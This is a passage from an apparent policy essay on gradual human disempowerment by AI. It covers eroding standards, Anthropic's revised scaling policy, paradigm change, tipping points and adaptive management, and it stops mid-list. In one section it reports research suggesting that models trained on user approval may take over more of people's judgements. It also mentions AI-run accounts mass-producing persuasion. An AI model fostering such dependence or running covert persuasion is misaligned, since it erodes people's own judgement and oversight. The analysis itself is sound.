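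Working harder to close the gap doesn't stop the decline. If people aim to close it in one year instead of two, the gap settles at about 4.4 points, but influence still falls by more than half a point a year. In this model, the fall ends only when the standard stops following performance. A real decline might end sooner, for instance if a scandal over wrongful refusals made people demand the old standard again.

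### Do people accept more than they used to?

Surveys that repeat a question could show whether people now accept AI decisions they once rejected. Two American series suggest the opposite. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. Surveys by the motoring organisation AAA found that the share of people who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, then fell to 61 per cent by 2025.

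The AAA question is more relevant, since a passenger in such a car accepts the machine's decisions. Neither series covers benefit claims or hiring, and people probably had different systems in mind in 2021 and 2025. Still, these answers do not support the idea that Americans' stated standards are slipping.

People may delegate more to AI even while they tell pollsters they are worried. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Two of the researchers were at Anthropic when they did the study, and two others had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

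Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users asked Claude to write every romantic message they sent, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and changed little or nothing. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

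Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train models to win this approval, the models may learn to take over more of people's judgements, and users may come to expect it.

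But this isn't yet evidence of an eroding standard. Sharma and colleagues are unsure of the cause. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the models more. The classification is also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels. A model that rated everything "mild" would still fall within one level in all but the severe cases. And the study didn't measure how much control users thought they ought to keep.

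### Anthropic's pause pledge

Changes in a company's written promises are easier to trace because each version is dated. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

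Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the safeguards for more capable models impossible to achieve alone.

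The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, mention another problem with the old policy. The company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

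The change resembles an eroding goal because Anthropic gave up a requirement that it expected to miss. The standard also now depends more on other companies' performance. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted this policy, each might wait for the others to act first.

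The comparison fits less well in other respects. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy can also raise standards, because Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost.

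In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but concluded that admitting the constraints was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Eleven of them had adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its own.

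Anthropic's conduct has since become more cautious in some ways. In November, besides delaying its next model, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So its performance hasn't simply declined along with its standard. But Anthropic chose when to pause and can choose when to end the pause, and outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

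### When a lower standard makes sense

People may also demand less human control because machines have become better, and they may be right. Office buildings once employed lift operators, and many passengers distrusted lifts without them. Hardly anyone wants the operators back. Passengers still expect lifts to be at least as safe as before, but they now rely on alarms, emergency brakes and inspectors instead of an operator.

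Autopilots are a more mixed case. Flying became much safer as airlines automated it, so passengers had good reason to accept the change, but pilots became worse at flying by hand, an important backup skill. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it had found an increase in handling errors.

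Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction for individuals. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but not necessarily any power. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. This definition covers a person's present situation, so it could miss a loss of bargaining power. For example, a translator who happily lets AI do her work may no longer be able to strike effectively.

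Several kinds of evidence could separate a sound change from a slipping standard.

| Evidence | Sound response to better machines | Slipping standard |
|---|---|---|
| When the standard fell | After tests showed that the machine did the job well | After people or companies had failed to meet it |
| Results measured by outsiders | They hold steady or improve | They get worse, or nobody measures them |
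| What happens when the machine fails | People take over successfully in regular drills | Nobody has practised |
| What people think once they learn what used to be normal | They still accept the change | They want the old standard back |

A survey could test whether people accept AI's role in deciding benefit claims partly because they have forgotten how many claims caseworkers used to decide without it. Researchers would tell a random half of the respondents the earlier number, then ask everyone whether they accept the present system. If the informed half accepted it less, forgetting would explain some of the acceptance.

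A lack of complaints is poor evidence either way. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites Moore and colleagues' finding that people's idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years. After that, they remark less on extreme temperatures, but their posts don't become less negative, so they have stopped noticing the change without adapting to it. If complaints about automated refusals fall, the welfare office should still check whether wrongful refusals have fallen too.

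### Keeping a standard in place

Meadows' remedy was to hold goals "absolute" and to base expectations on the best past performance instead of the worst. For the welfare office, an absolute standard might be that no more than 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, and that at least 50 caseworkers can judge 90 per cent of sample claims correctly without AI. A relative standard, such as "better than last year" or "as good as other offices", could slip along with performance.

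The office should set a fixed standard for the result and for its own ability to manage without the machine, and leave the method open. A law requiring a person in every lift would have preserved the operators' jobs and done little for safety. Which results deserve this protection depends on a society's goals.

The office also needs a record of where it started, preferably in scores and counts. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares written accounts of extreme weather over several centuries with natural traces of the climate. The differences suggest that the writers judged droughts and floods against recent years, so the archives contain the same bias as people's memories. A caseworker's recollection that the office "used to be more careful" would have the same weakness.

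Anthropic keeps such a record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves former goals in their original wording, with their target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic reports that it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. The company assessed its own success, but readers can at least compare the reported result with the original goal.

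A record helps only if someone uses it to pull the standard back up. In the illustrative model, suppose regular reviews pull the standard towards the original 100 points as strongly as performance pulls it down, also over eight years. The decline then stops with the standard at 90 and influence at 80.

Another safeguard is to make it harder to lower the standard. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes requiring a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions concerned with long-term risks. Sahoo supports the argument with a simulation but no field data. Sahoo also warns against locking today's values into AI systems, and a supermajority rule could likewise lock in a mistaken standard.

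Requiring an ordinary public vote may do little to stop a standard from slipping. The US Congress has to vote before the government can borrow beyond a legal limit, and it has raised, extended or redefined that limit at least 78 times since 1960. The votes made each increase public, but they became routine. Meadows used the federal deficit as an example of drift, because a deficit of $100 billion had once seemed shameful, but by 1991 one of more than $300 billion hardly attracted comment.

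Requiring a specific reason to weaken a standard may work better. Since 1987, the US Clean Water Act has generally prevented regulators from renewing a factory's permit with weaker pollution limits. They can make an exception if, for instance, new information shows that a weaker limit would have been justified from the start. A similar rule would let the welfare office reduce human review after publishing tests that showed the AI system was more accurate, but not because caseworkers had fallen behind.

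The Act also has an exception for a factory that installs and properly runs the required equipment but still can't meet its limit. Regulators may then relax the limit to the level the factory achieved. This lets the goal erode, but only as far as the national minimum standard for that kind of factory.

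## Changing goals and shared assumptions

If the welfare office exists mainly to reduce spending, its managers will keep finding reasons to relax the standard for wrongful refusals. In Meadows' terms, the office's goal (level 3) might be to clear claims cheaply, and the paradigm behind that goal (level 2) might be the belief that judging a claim is a kind of processing, which the fastest processor should do.

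Institutions can announce a new goal without adopting it. In *Thinking in Systems*, published posthumously in 2008, Meadows told readers to infer a system's purpose from its behavior, not its stated goals. If a government says it cares about the environment but puts little money or effort into protecting it, environmental protection is not its goal.

This rule needs care, because an institution can fail at something it is trying to do. A hospital with a high death rate doesn't aim to kill its patients. The best evidence of an institution's aims is what it does when two of them conflict, such as when the welfare office has to choose between a training budget and a faster system.

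Meadows' main example of a changed goal in her 1999 essay was Ronald Reagan, who as US president repeatedly said he wanted to get the government off people's backs. She thought he had transformed public debate. By her own rule, the system's goal changed less than the debate did. Federal spending was about 22 per cent of GDP when he took office and about 21 per cent when he left, although he cut the top rate of income tax from 70 to 28 per cent.

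### New goals for public bodies

Wales has tried to give its public sector new goals by law. As Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, the 2015 Act now covers 55 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards. They must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and report progress every year. A Future Generations Commissioner can review their conduct and make recommendations, which the bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow.

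Ten years later, the Act seems to have changed what officials say more than what they decide. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* reports that the Act has changed conversations, informed some decisions and led to some changes in practice, but has not brought the system-wide change its supporters intended. A committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, reached a similar conclusion in *Fit for the Future* (2026). One witness, the Institute of Welsh Affairs, warned of "future-generations washing", in which public bodies adopt the Act's language while working against its aims.

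Some of the reported progress consists of documents that may lead to practical measures, such as better flood defences, but are not practical measures themselves. For example, all 13 of the boards that bring local services together are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the Commissioner's 2025 report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

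The best candidate for a decision changed by the Act is First Minister Mark Drakeford's 2019 rejection of a £1.4 billion motorway relief road near Newport, which a planning inspector had supported. The Commissioner had cited the Act in opposing the road. But Drakeford cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so nobody can say how much the Act contributed. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that they had the same difficulty judging the Act's effects in general.

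The Act's supporters can fairly reply that Brexit and the pandemic diverted public bodies, and that the Welsh government always expected the change to take 20 years. Enforcement is also weak. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the Commissioner has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The committee wants the government to consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court. In Meadows' terms, a change of goals at level 3 may need a rule at level 5 before it affects decisions.

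New Zealand instead began with funding, in a 2019 "wellbeing budget" that made mental health one of five priorities and gave it NZ$1.9 billion. By Meadows' test, that spending is better evidence of a changed goal than a mission statement. Results came more slowly, and by 2021 opponents were complaining that hospitals had gained only five acute mental health beds, although much of the money was for care outside hospitals. The government that took office in 2023 dropped the "wellbeing" label, which suggests that a goal tied to one party may last only until that party loses an election.

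### Companies with a public purpose

An ordinary American company can also write a new goal into its charter by becoming a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, where many of these companies register, directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a translator who loses her job to the company's product can't sue under this law on that basis. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

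Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days, including when it made its pause pledge and when it dropped the pledge. Its legal goal was broad enough to allow both. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status in 2024, and the public learned of it only the following year.

Before OpenAI's conversion in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to decide whether to oppose the plan. Because they could have blocked something the company wanted, they got OpenAI to agree that its directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. Outsiders still can't see what the directors consider, but a court could examine their records.

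### How a paradigm changes

Meadows knew that societies strongly resist changing their paradigms, but she gave advice on how to change them. She took this advice from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework and set aside results that don't fit. When these anomalies accumulate, some scientists lose confidence in the framework, and a rival may replace it.

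Meadows turned Kuhn's account of how sciences had changed into advice for reformers. She told them to keep pointing out the old paradigm's failures, speak confidently from the new one, get people who hold it into visible and powerful positions, and spend their time on the open-minded majority rather than on reactionaries. But Kuhn's account doesn't show that these tactics work in politics.

In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), the political scientist Peter Hall tested a version of Kuhn's model on British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. He distinguishes three orders of change, which resemble a short version of Meadows' list.

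| Order | What changes | Example from old-age pensions | British example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The setting of a policy instrument | The size of the pension | The yearly adjustment of taxes and interest rates |
| Second | The instrument itself | A savings scheme replaces the pension | Limits in pounds on what each department could spend, from 1976 |
| Third | The goals, along with the instruments and settings | The state no longer aims to prevent poverty in old age | Low inflation replaces low unemployment as the main aim |

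Officials made the first- and second-order changes largely by themselves, in response to problems with earlier policies. These changes did not add up to a third-order change, which involved politicians, newspapers, financial markets and an election. This supports Meadows' distinction between shallow and deep levels, at least in one country and one field.

### Market liberalism: thirty-two years to power

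In 1947, the economist Friedrich Hayek invited intellectuals to Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland to revive the case for free markets. At the time, most Western governments followed John Maynard Keynes in thinking they should manage the economy to keep people in work. Hayek advised Antony Fisher, a British businessman, to influence intellectuals before politicians, and in 1955 Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs. It published pamphlets for journalists, academics and students. Governments took little notice for most of the next 20 years.

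Then, in the 1970s, Keynesian policy began to fail. Inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Treasury's theory could neither predict nor explain. Governments tried to save the theory by negotiating wages with the unions, but Hall argues that this undermined the theory's main attraction, the promise of managing the economy without interfering in individual firms. In 1976, a run on the pound forced Britain to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

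As the Treasury lost authority, public debate over competing economic ideas grew outside it. New research institutes opened, banks hired economists and newspapers gave more space to monetarism, the theory that governments can control inflation by limiting the money supply. Most British economists remained Keynesian. Margaret Thatcher adopted monetarism partly because it offered a new argument for things her party already wanted, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. After winning the 1979 election, she appointed monetarists to key committees and promoted sympathetic officials. By 1982, the Treasury's routines followed monetarist ideas.

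Hall's best evidence that ideas mattered is a comparison with Edward Heath. Heath also won an election, in 1970, on promises to reduce inflation and the role of the state, but he reversed course when unemployment rose. Thatcher faced similar pressure and kept to her policies. Hall argues that she had a worked-out theory to justify refusing to change course, whereas Heath had only Keynesian theory, in which the remedy for unemployment was to spend. But Thatcher had also seen what happened to Heath, so theory may not be the only reason they acted differently.

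Monetarism itself did badly, and by 1985 the government had almost entirely abandoned its strict targets for the money supply. But the new goals that the theory had helped to establish remained in place. Low inflation was still the main aim, and the state's role in the economy continued to shrink.

The organisers did not cause the oil shock or the inflation, and a crisis alone does not guarantee a new paradigm. *Paradigms and Paradox* points out that the financial crisis of 2008 should have produced a third-order change by Hall's account, but didn't. *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* adds that governments may revise a failing paradigm rather than replace it completely, as Britain did with Keynesianism in the 1960s. The British case suggests that a new paradigm requires a crisis, a prepared alternative and a party that wants to use it. But it is one case, and historians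 remember the pamphleteers who won. Nobody has counted how many similar groups spent 30 years on ideas that governments never adopted.

### Degrowth: fifty years without a government

Degrowth is the proposal that rich countries deliberately reduce production and consumption to protect the environment, while sharing what they have more equally. The French philosopher André Gorz used the word in 1972, the year Meadows and her colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*. A movement formed in France in the early 2000s and held its first international conference in Paris in 2008. The European Parliament hosted a large conference called "Beyond Growth" in 2023, but no national government has adopted degrowth.

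Its supporters used many of the same means as the market liberals, including journals, conferences and sympathetic politicians. They also had crises, in 2008 and 2020, but people experienced the shrinking economy as lost jobs and closed businesses, and wanted growth back. These crises didn't discredit growth as inflation had discredited the Keynesians, because a recession looks like a lack of growth.

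Degrowth also lacked the detailed policies that Thatcher could use. In 2024, Savin and van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and found that almost 90 per cent offered opinions instead of analysis. A finance minister would want to know how to pay for pensions from a shrinking tax base. Still, market liberalism would probably have looked like a failure too in 1972, after 25 years of organising and in the year of Heath's reversal.

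### How many committed people does it take?

Campaigners often say that a movement needs to convince only a quarter of the population. The figure comes from an experiment that Centola, Becker and colleagues reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

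The researchers then added people who had secret instructions to keep using a new name. In the five groups where these people made up at most 21 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, one more person with these instructions was enough to make the new name spread.

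An illustrative calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that each participant remembers the last 12 meetings and uses whichever name was more common, so they switch once at least seven of those meetings involved the new name. If 15 per cent of the people they meet use the new name, their chance of switching is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, it is about 1.4 per cent, or 20 times as high. Each person who switches then raises the chance for everyone else.

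The experiment is a long way from national politics:

- The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, apart from the money they earned by agreeing. People have wages, status and convictions at stake in how society uses AI.
- Everyone in a group could meet everyone else. Citizens mostly talk to people like themselves.
- Nobody was committed to the old name. In *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, a model with two rival committed groups, a large enough group on one side removes the tipping point, and its opponents can make only gradual gains.
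- The planted participants never gave in. A quarter of American adults is about 67 million people, and very few of those who agree with a campaign in a poll are that committed.

Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value, and other models give very different results. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), an almost arbitrarily small minority can overturn a convention when people are somewhat reluctant to give it up. Who the committed people are may matter more than their number. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* reports that 17 to 20 per cent of a market can be enough for a new technology to take over, but some researchers think this share must include influential and well-connected people. The British monetarists were few, but they included the editor of The Times and a future prime minister.

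### Four assumptions about AI

At least four assumptions about AI compete in public life, and each has different implications for human influence.

| Assumption | Who promotes it | What follows for human influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a race | The US government, many investors | Keeping people in decisions is a handicap unless rivals do it too |
| AI is a tool | The Vatican, the Chinese government in its industrial plans, some computer scientists | People stay in charge, so the main question is how they use it |
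| AI is a successor | A few AI researchers | Losing influence is natural, and perhaps desirable |
| AI is something to pace | Some AI companies and their employees, campaign groups | People need time to prepare, but may still hand over the work |

A government can act on more than one assumption about AI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and that December it cited the need to win the race to justify challenging state AI laws. It also signed a safety accord with AI companies in September 2026.

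The Vatican's 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova* treats AI as a tool that should complement human intelligence, not replace it. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also presents AI as a means to other ends, but aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 90 per cent of key areas by 2030. Two institutions can therefore both call AI a tool and disagree about how much work to give it. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, has argued since 2023 that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fear.

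Most Americans seem to hold the first and last assumptions at once. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so more than half must have given both answers. A campaigner could find majority support for either side by choosing which question to ask.

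It is hard to tell whether anyone has changed these assumptions on purpose. Nearly all of the rise in Americans' concern about AI that Pew recorded came between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, campaigners published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the risks. But millions of people also first used ChatGPT in that period, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of the warnings.

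Official assumptions have followed elections more closely than public opinion. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Public concern barely changed over that period. This fits Hall's view that a paradigm takes hold when its supporters gain authority. It may also explain why AI companies' requests for limits in 2026, which came without a change of government, produced no quick results.

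Pacing would not necessarily protect human influence even if everyone accepted it. The race and pacing assumptions are both mainly about speed, and a country could move slowly and carefully towards a system in which AI decides every benefit claim. Gradual disempowerment depends more on the assumption that a decision is good if it is accurate and cheap, whoever makes it. Someone who values people's part in governing themselves for its own sake would object to AI deciding every claim even if it made no mistakes. Governments give far less attention to whether it matters who decides than to the race.

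### Method, time and manipulation

Researchers have no agreed method for changing paradigms. Davelaar (2021), in *Transformation for sustainability*, traces environmental damage to a mistaken view of people as separate from nature, and recommends new metaphors and a different way of thinking. The study is conceptual, and its practical evidence comes from designers who imitate nature. Their work doesn't show that a whole society can learn to think as they do.

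The British case offers some guidance but not a complete method. A group could record where the present assumption fails, work out an alternative in enough detail for a minister to use, and look for a party that would benefit from adopting it. For the welfare office, this might mean preparing a costed plan for deciding claims with fewer automated steps, so that it is ready when a scandal breaks.

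Time is a more serious problem. If a new paradigm takes 32 years, AI may have taken over most of the work before it arrives. Adoption can be fast, though, even when preparation is slow. Britain's third-order change took about six years once the crisis came, and *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that handshakes suddenly became inappropriate when Covid-19 broke out. But Thatcher needed voters, who were also workers and taxpayers. A crisis that comes after people have lost much of their influence may discredit the old assumption without enabling them to replace it. Changing assumptions is therefore a poor substitute for measures that preserve influence in the meantime. Changing the goals of a single institution can be quicker, since a minister could tell the welfare office next month to judge its managers on wrongful refusals instead of speed.

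A campaign to change people's assumptions can also take away the influence it claims to protect. Centola and colleagues suggest that their results may apply to governments that plant people in online discussions, and cite research on the Chinese government's use of commenters to distract from public grievances. AI makes this much cheaper, because one operator can run thousands of accounts that always argue for the same view. A group that used such accounts to persuade people that human judgement matters would be bypassing that judgement.

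All politics involves persuasion, so the objection can't rule out every campaign. A reasonable test is whether the campaign would still work if its audience knew who was behind it, who paid for it and what they wanted. The Institute of Economic Affairs published under its own name, but it took money from the tobacco industry and has not fully disclosed its donors, so it would pass only in part.

Even with openness, one group's values could crowd out everyone else's. Sahoo argues that rules for AI and culture would themselves disempower most of the world's communities if they reflected only the values of the technologically dominant ones. Sahoo proposes letting communities opt out of cultural rules that conflict with their values. The opt-out protects minorities, but some communities might use it to choose more automation. A campaign for human influence would then have to accept their choice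 or try to change their minds.

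## Small steps and adaptive management instead of leverage

A campaign to change a society's assumptions can run for decades before anyone knows whether it targeted the right ones. The political scientist Charles Lindblom, the philosopher Karl Popper and the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters preferred steps whose results people could see and correct. Each gave different reasons to doubt that reformers can know in advance where the leverage is.

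### Why nobody may know where the leverage is

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials settle their goals, list every option and use a theory to predict all the consequences. He thought this was impossible for complex problems, because officials lack the time and information and people disagree about the goals. In practice, officials use the "branch" method. They compare a few options that differ slightly from the present policy, choose one, see what happens and compare again. Since most of the system stays as it was, they only have to predict the effects of the change.

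The branch method also works when people disagree about goals. In Lindblom's example, American liberals and conservatives both supported extending old-age insurance. The liberals wanted a stronger welfare state, and the conservatives wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions. A debate about the goals of the system would have divided them.

Lindblom accepted that officials who work this way overlook important consequences. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he relied on other people to point these out, because he believed every important interest has a watchdog. According to *Lindblom's lament*, by 1979 he could claim with some justification that most policy problems leave no alternative to small steps and trial and error.

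Popper argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. The encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering* summarizes his conclusion that only small reforms, continuously amended as people learn from experience, can be rationally justified. He also argued that people who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. By "piecemeal" he meant one institution at a time, and his examples included unemployment insurance, which is a large change for the people it covers.

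Holling and Walters wanted to design each step to teach as much as possible. In *Adaptive management: where are we now?*, Rist traces their method, adaptive management, to the mid-1970s and attributes it partly to frustration with predictive models. In *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning By Doing* (1990), Walters and Holling point out that managing an ecosystem changes it, so surprises are inevitable, and they propose policies that produce knowledge as well as food or timber.

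Managers begin with a rough model, which they use to rule out hopeless options and find the gaps in their knowledge. They then fill those gaps with experiments at the scale of the real policy. The model can save money even when it can't predict much. On the Kootenai River in North America, sturgeon stopped reproducing successfully after a dam was built. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reports that a model ruled out two explanations by timing alone. Loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years sooner, and loss of nutrients would have caused it several years later.

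But Walters also found that several models often fit past data equally well and make "violently different predictions" about what a policy will do. Loop diagrams have the same problem. Two groups could each draw one that explains why caseworkers at the welfare office are losing skill, and recommend opposite remedies.

### The Glen Canyon floods

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona has held back the Colorado River since 1963. It traps nearly all the sand the river used to carry into the Grand Canyon from upstream, and the canyon's beaches shrank. In spring 1996, the dam's operators released about 1,270 cubic metres of water per second for a week to lift sand from the riverbed onto the banks.

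The beaches grew within days, but much of the new sand washed away within months. Measurements showed that a lot of it had come from older sandbars, not from the riverbed. The river quickly carries off most of the sand that side streams bring in, whereas scientists had assumed that this sand builds up on the bed for years. The operators therefore timed the next large floods, in 2004 and 2008, to follow fresh deliveries of sand. Since 2012, a standing protocol has let them release a flood when enough new sand has arrived.

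Walters had warned in 1997 that restoring spring floods could harm the canyon's rainbow trout, but after the flood of March 2008, young trout survived much better than before and their numbers rose. This worried biologists because trout eat and compete with the humpback chub, a rare native fish.

Another experiment was less informative. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed trout from part of the river, and the number of chub increased. But a drought had lowered the reservoir, so the dam was releasing warmer water, which also suits chub. Trout declined in an untreated stretch too, so nobody could say how much the removals had helped the chub.

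The floods showed that a belief about sand was wrong, whereas more modelling might have left it uncorrected. But the operators took eight years to run a second large flood with better timing. If a welfare office took that long to correct its use of AI, it might have no experienced caseworkers left.

### Why most programmes failed

Glen Canyon is unusual because the experiments took place at all. Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners couldn't find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared or stalled at the modelling stage.

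Ten years later, in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) counted about 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never ran an experiment, and the few that did had serious monitoring problems. He attributed these failures to underfunded monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work.

A legal duty to adapt doesn't guarantee the monitoring that adaptation requires. California law required an adaptive approach to the state's marine reserves, and many people with a stake in them helped choose the sites. But Walters found little commitment to monitoring which reserves work, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*.

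Officials also have personal reasons to delay. An experiment brings immediate complaints and may fail in public, while a short delay may leave the decision to a successor. Scientists can benefit from delay too, because calls for more research bring them funding. On the Columbia River, agencies changed dam operations to help young salmon, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. They changed habitat and hatchery practices in the same period, so nobody could isolate the effect of the dam changes. Walters suggested alternating the new flows with the old ones in two-year blocks, which would have cost less and provided more information.

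Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, also concludes that adaptive management had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. *Adaptive management of biological systems* says it has arguably rarely improved biodiversity. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai point out in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* that many of the programmes lacked essential features of the method, so some of these failures are not fair tests of it. But a method that institutions rarely manage to carry out is a poor basis for an urgent policy, even if it would work when done properly.

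Learning for Sustainability's *Adaptive management* describes the regulation of duck hunting in North America as one of the most successful applications of the approach. Since 1995, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used several competing models to set the yearly rules for hunting mallards. Each model predicts the next spring's duck count, and those that predict well get more weight the following year. The agency already counted ducks every spring and had to set new rules every year, so it didn't have to find a new source of data or persuade anyone to reopen a settled decision.

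### The case for leverage, and the answer

A defender of leverage points could reply that small steps are how gradual disempowerment happens. Each year, the welfare office compares slightly more automation with its present practice and finds the change worthwhile. An office following Lindblom's method would approve every step. Lindblom relied on watchdogs as a safeguard, but here the watchdogs are unions, professions and voters, and AI weakens them as it spreads.

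Small steps also tend to leave in place the goal that causes the harm. An office that exists to clear claims cheaply could test 20 small changes and keep those that cut costs. Wrongful refusals could still rise, even though the experiments were sound.

Thresholds are a further problem for small steps. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, where it is easier to start relying on AI than to stop, a government that cut AI's benefit by a twentieth of its original size each year would see little movement back to unaided work until the thirteenth year, and it would probably have given up by then. Paz, who wants regulators to treat AI rules as interventions to test and revise, also says that small adjustments can't reverse some paths once a society has taken them.

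Walters' own cases support this objection. A landslide in the early twentieth century nearly eliminated pink salmon from the upper Fraser River in Canada. A few thousand fish appeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning. When officials proposed testing lighter fishing of another salmon species at one or a few spawning sites, Walters objected that the fish might spread to empty sites only if numbers rose across the whole river. A small trial could have failed even if the full policy would have worked.

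Half-measures can be worse than either extreme. On the Kootenai River, a modest spring flood might harm trout but be too small to help sturgeon. Similarly, a rule that makes caseworkers glance at every file could slow payments without preserving their skills.

These objections are strong against Lindblom's small departures but weaker against Walters, who wanted experiments large enough to show an effect. A wrong model also does the most damage at a threshold. A city that had demolished cheap housing because of Forrester's model could not have replaced the homes quickly once Jarzynka's corrections cast doubt on the benefit. Meadows' ranking is untested, so it can't justify that kind of risk by itself.

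### When to test first

Suppose a reform has an even chance of bringing 40 units of benefit or 20 units of lasting harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 10 units. A trial would subtract 3 units but reveal which outcome to expect, so the government would adopt the reform only if it works. If the government can still adopt the reform after the trial, testing first has an expected value of 17 units (half of 40, minus 3).

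But the government may lose influence during the trial and be unable to adopt the reform afterwards. If the chance of this is *q*, testing first is worth 20(1 − *q*) − 3. This falls to 10, the value of acting at once, when *q* is 35 per cent. If *q* is higher, acting at once is better.

If the government could undo a failed reform at a total loss of 5 units instead of 20, acting now would be worth 17.5 units. A separate trial would then be pointless, because the reform could serve as the trial.

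Three conditions therefore favour small steps:

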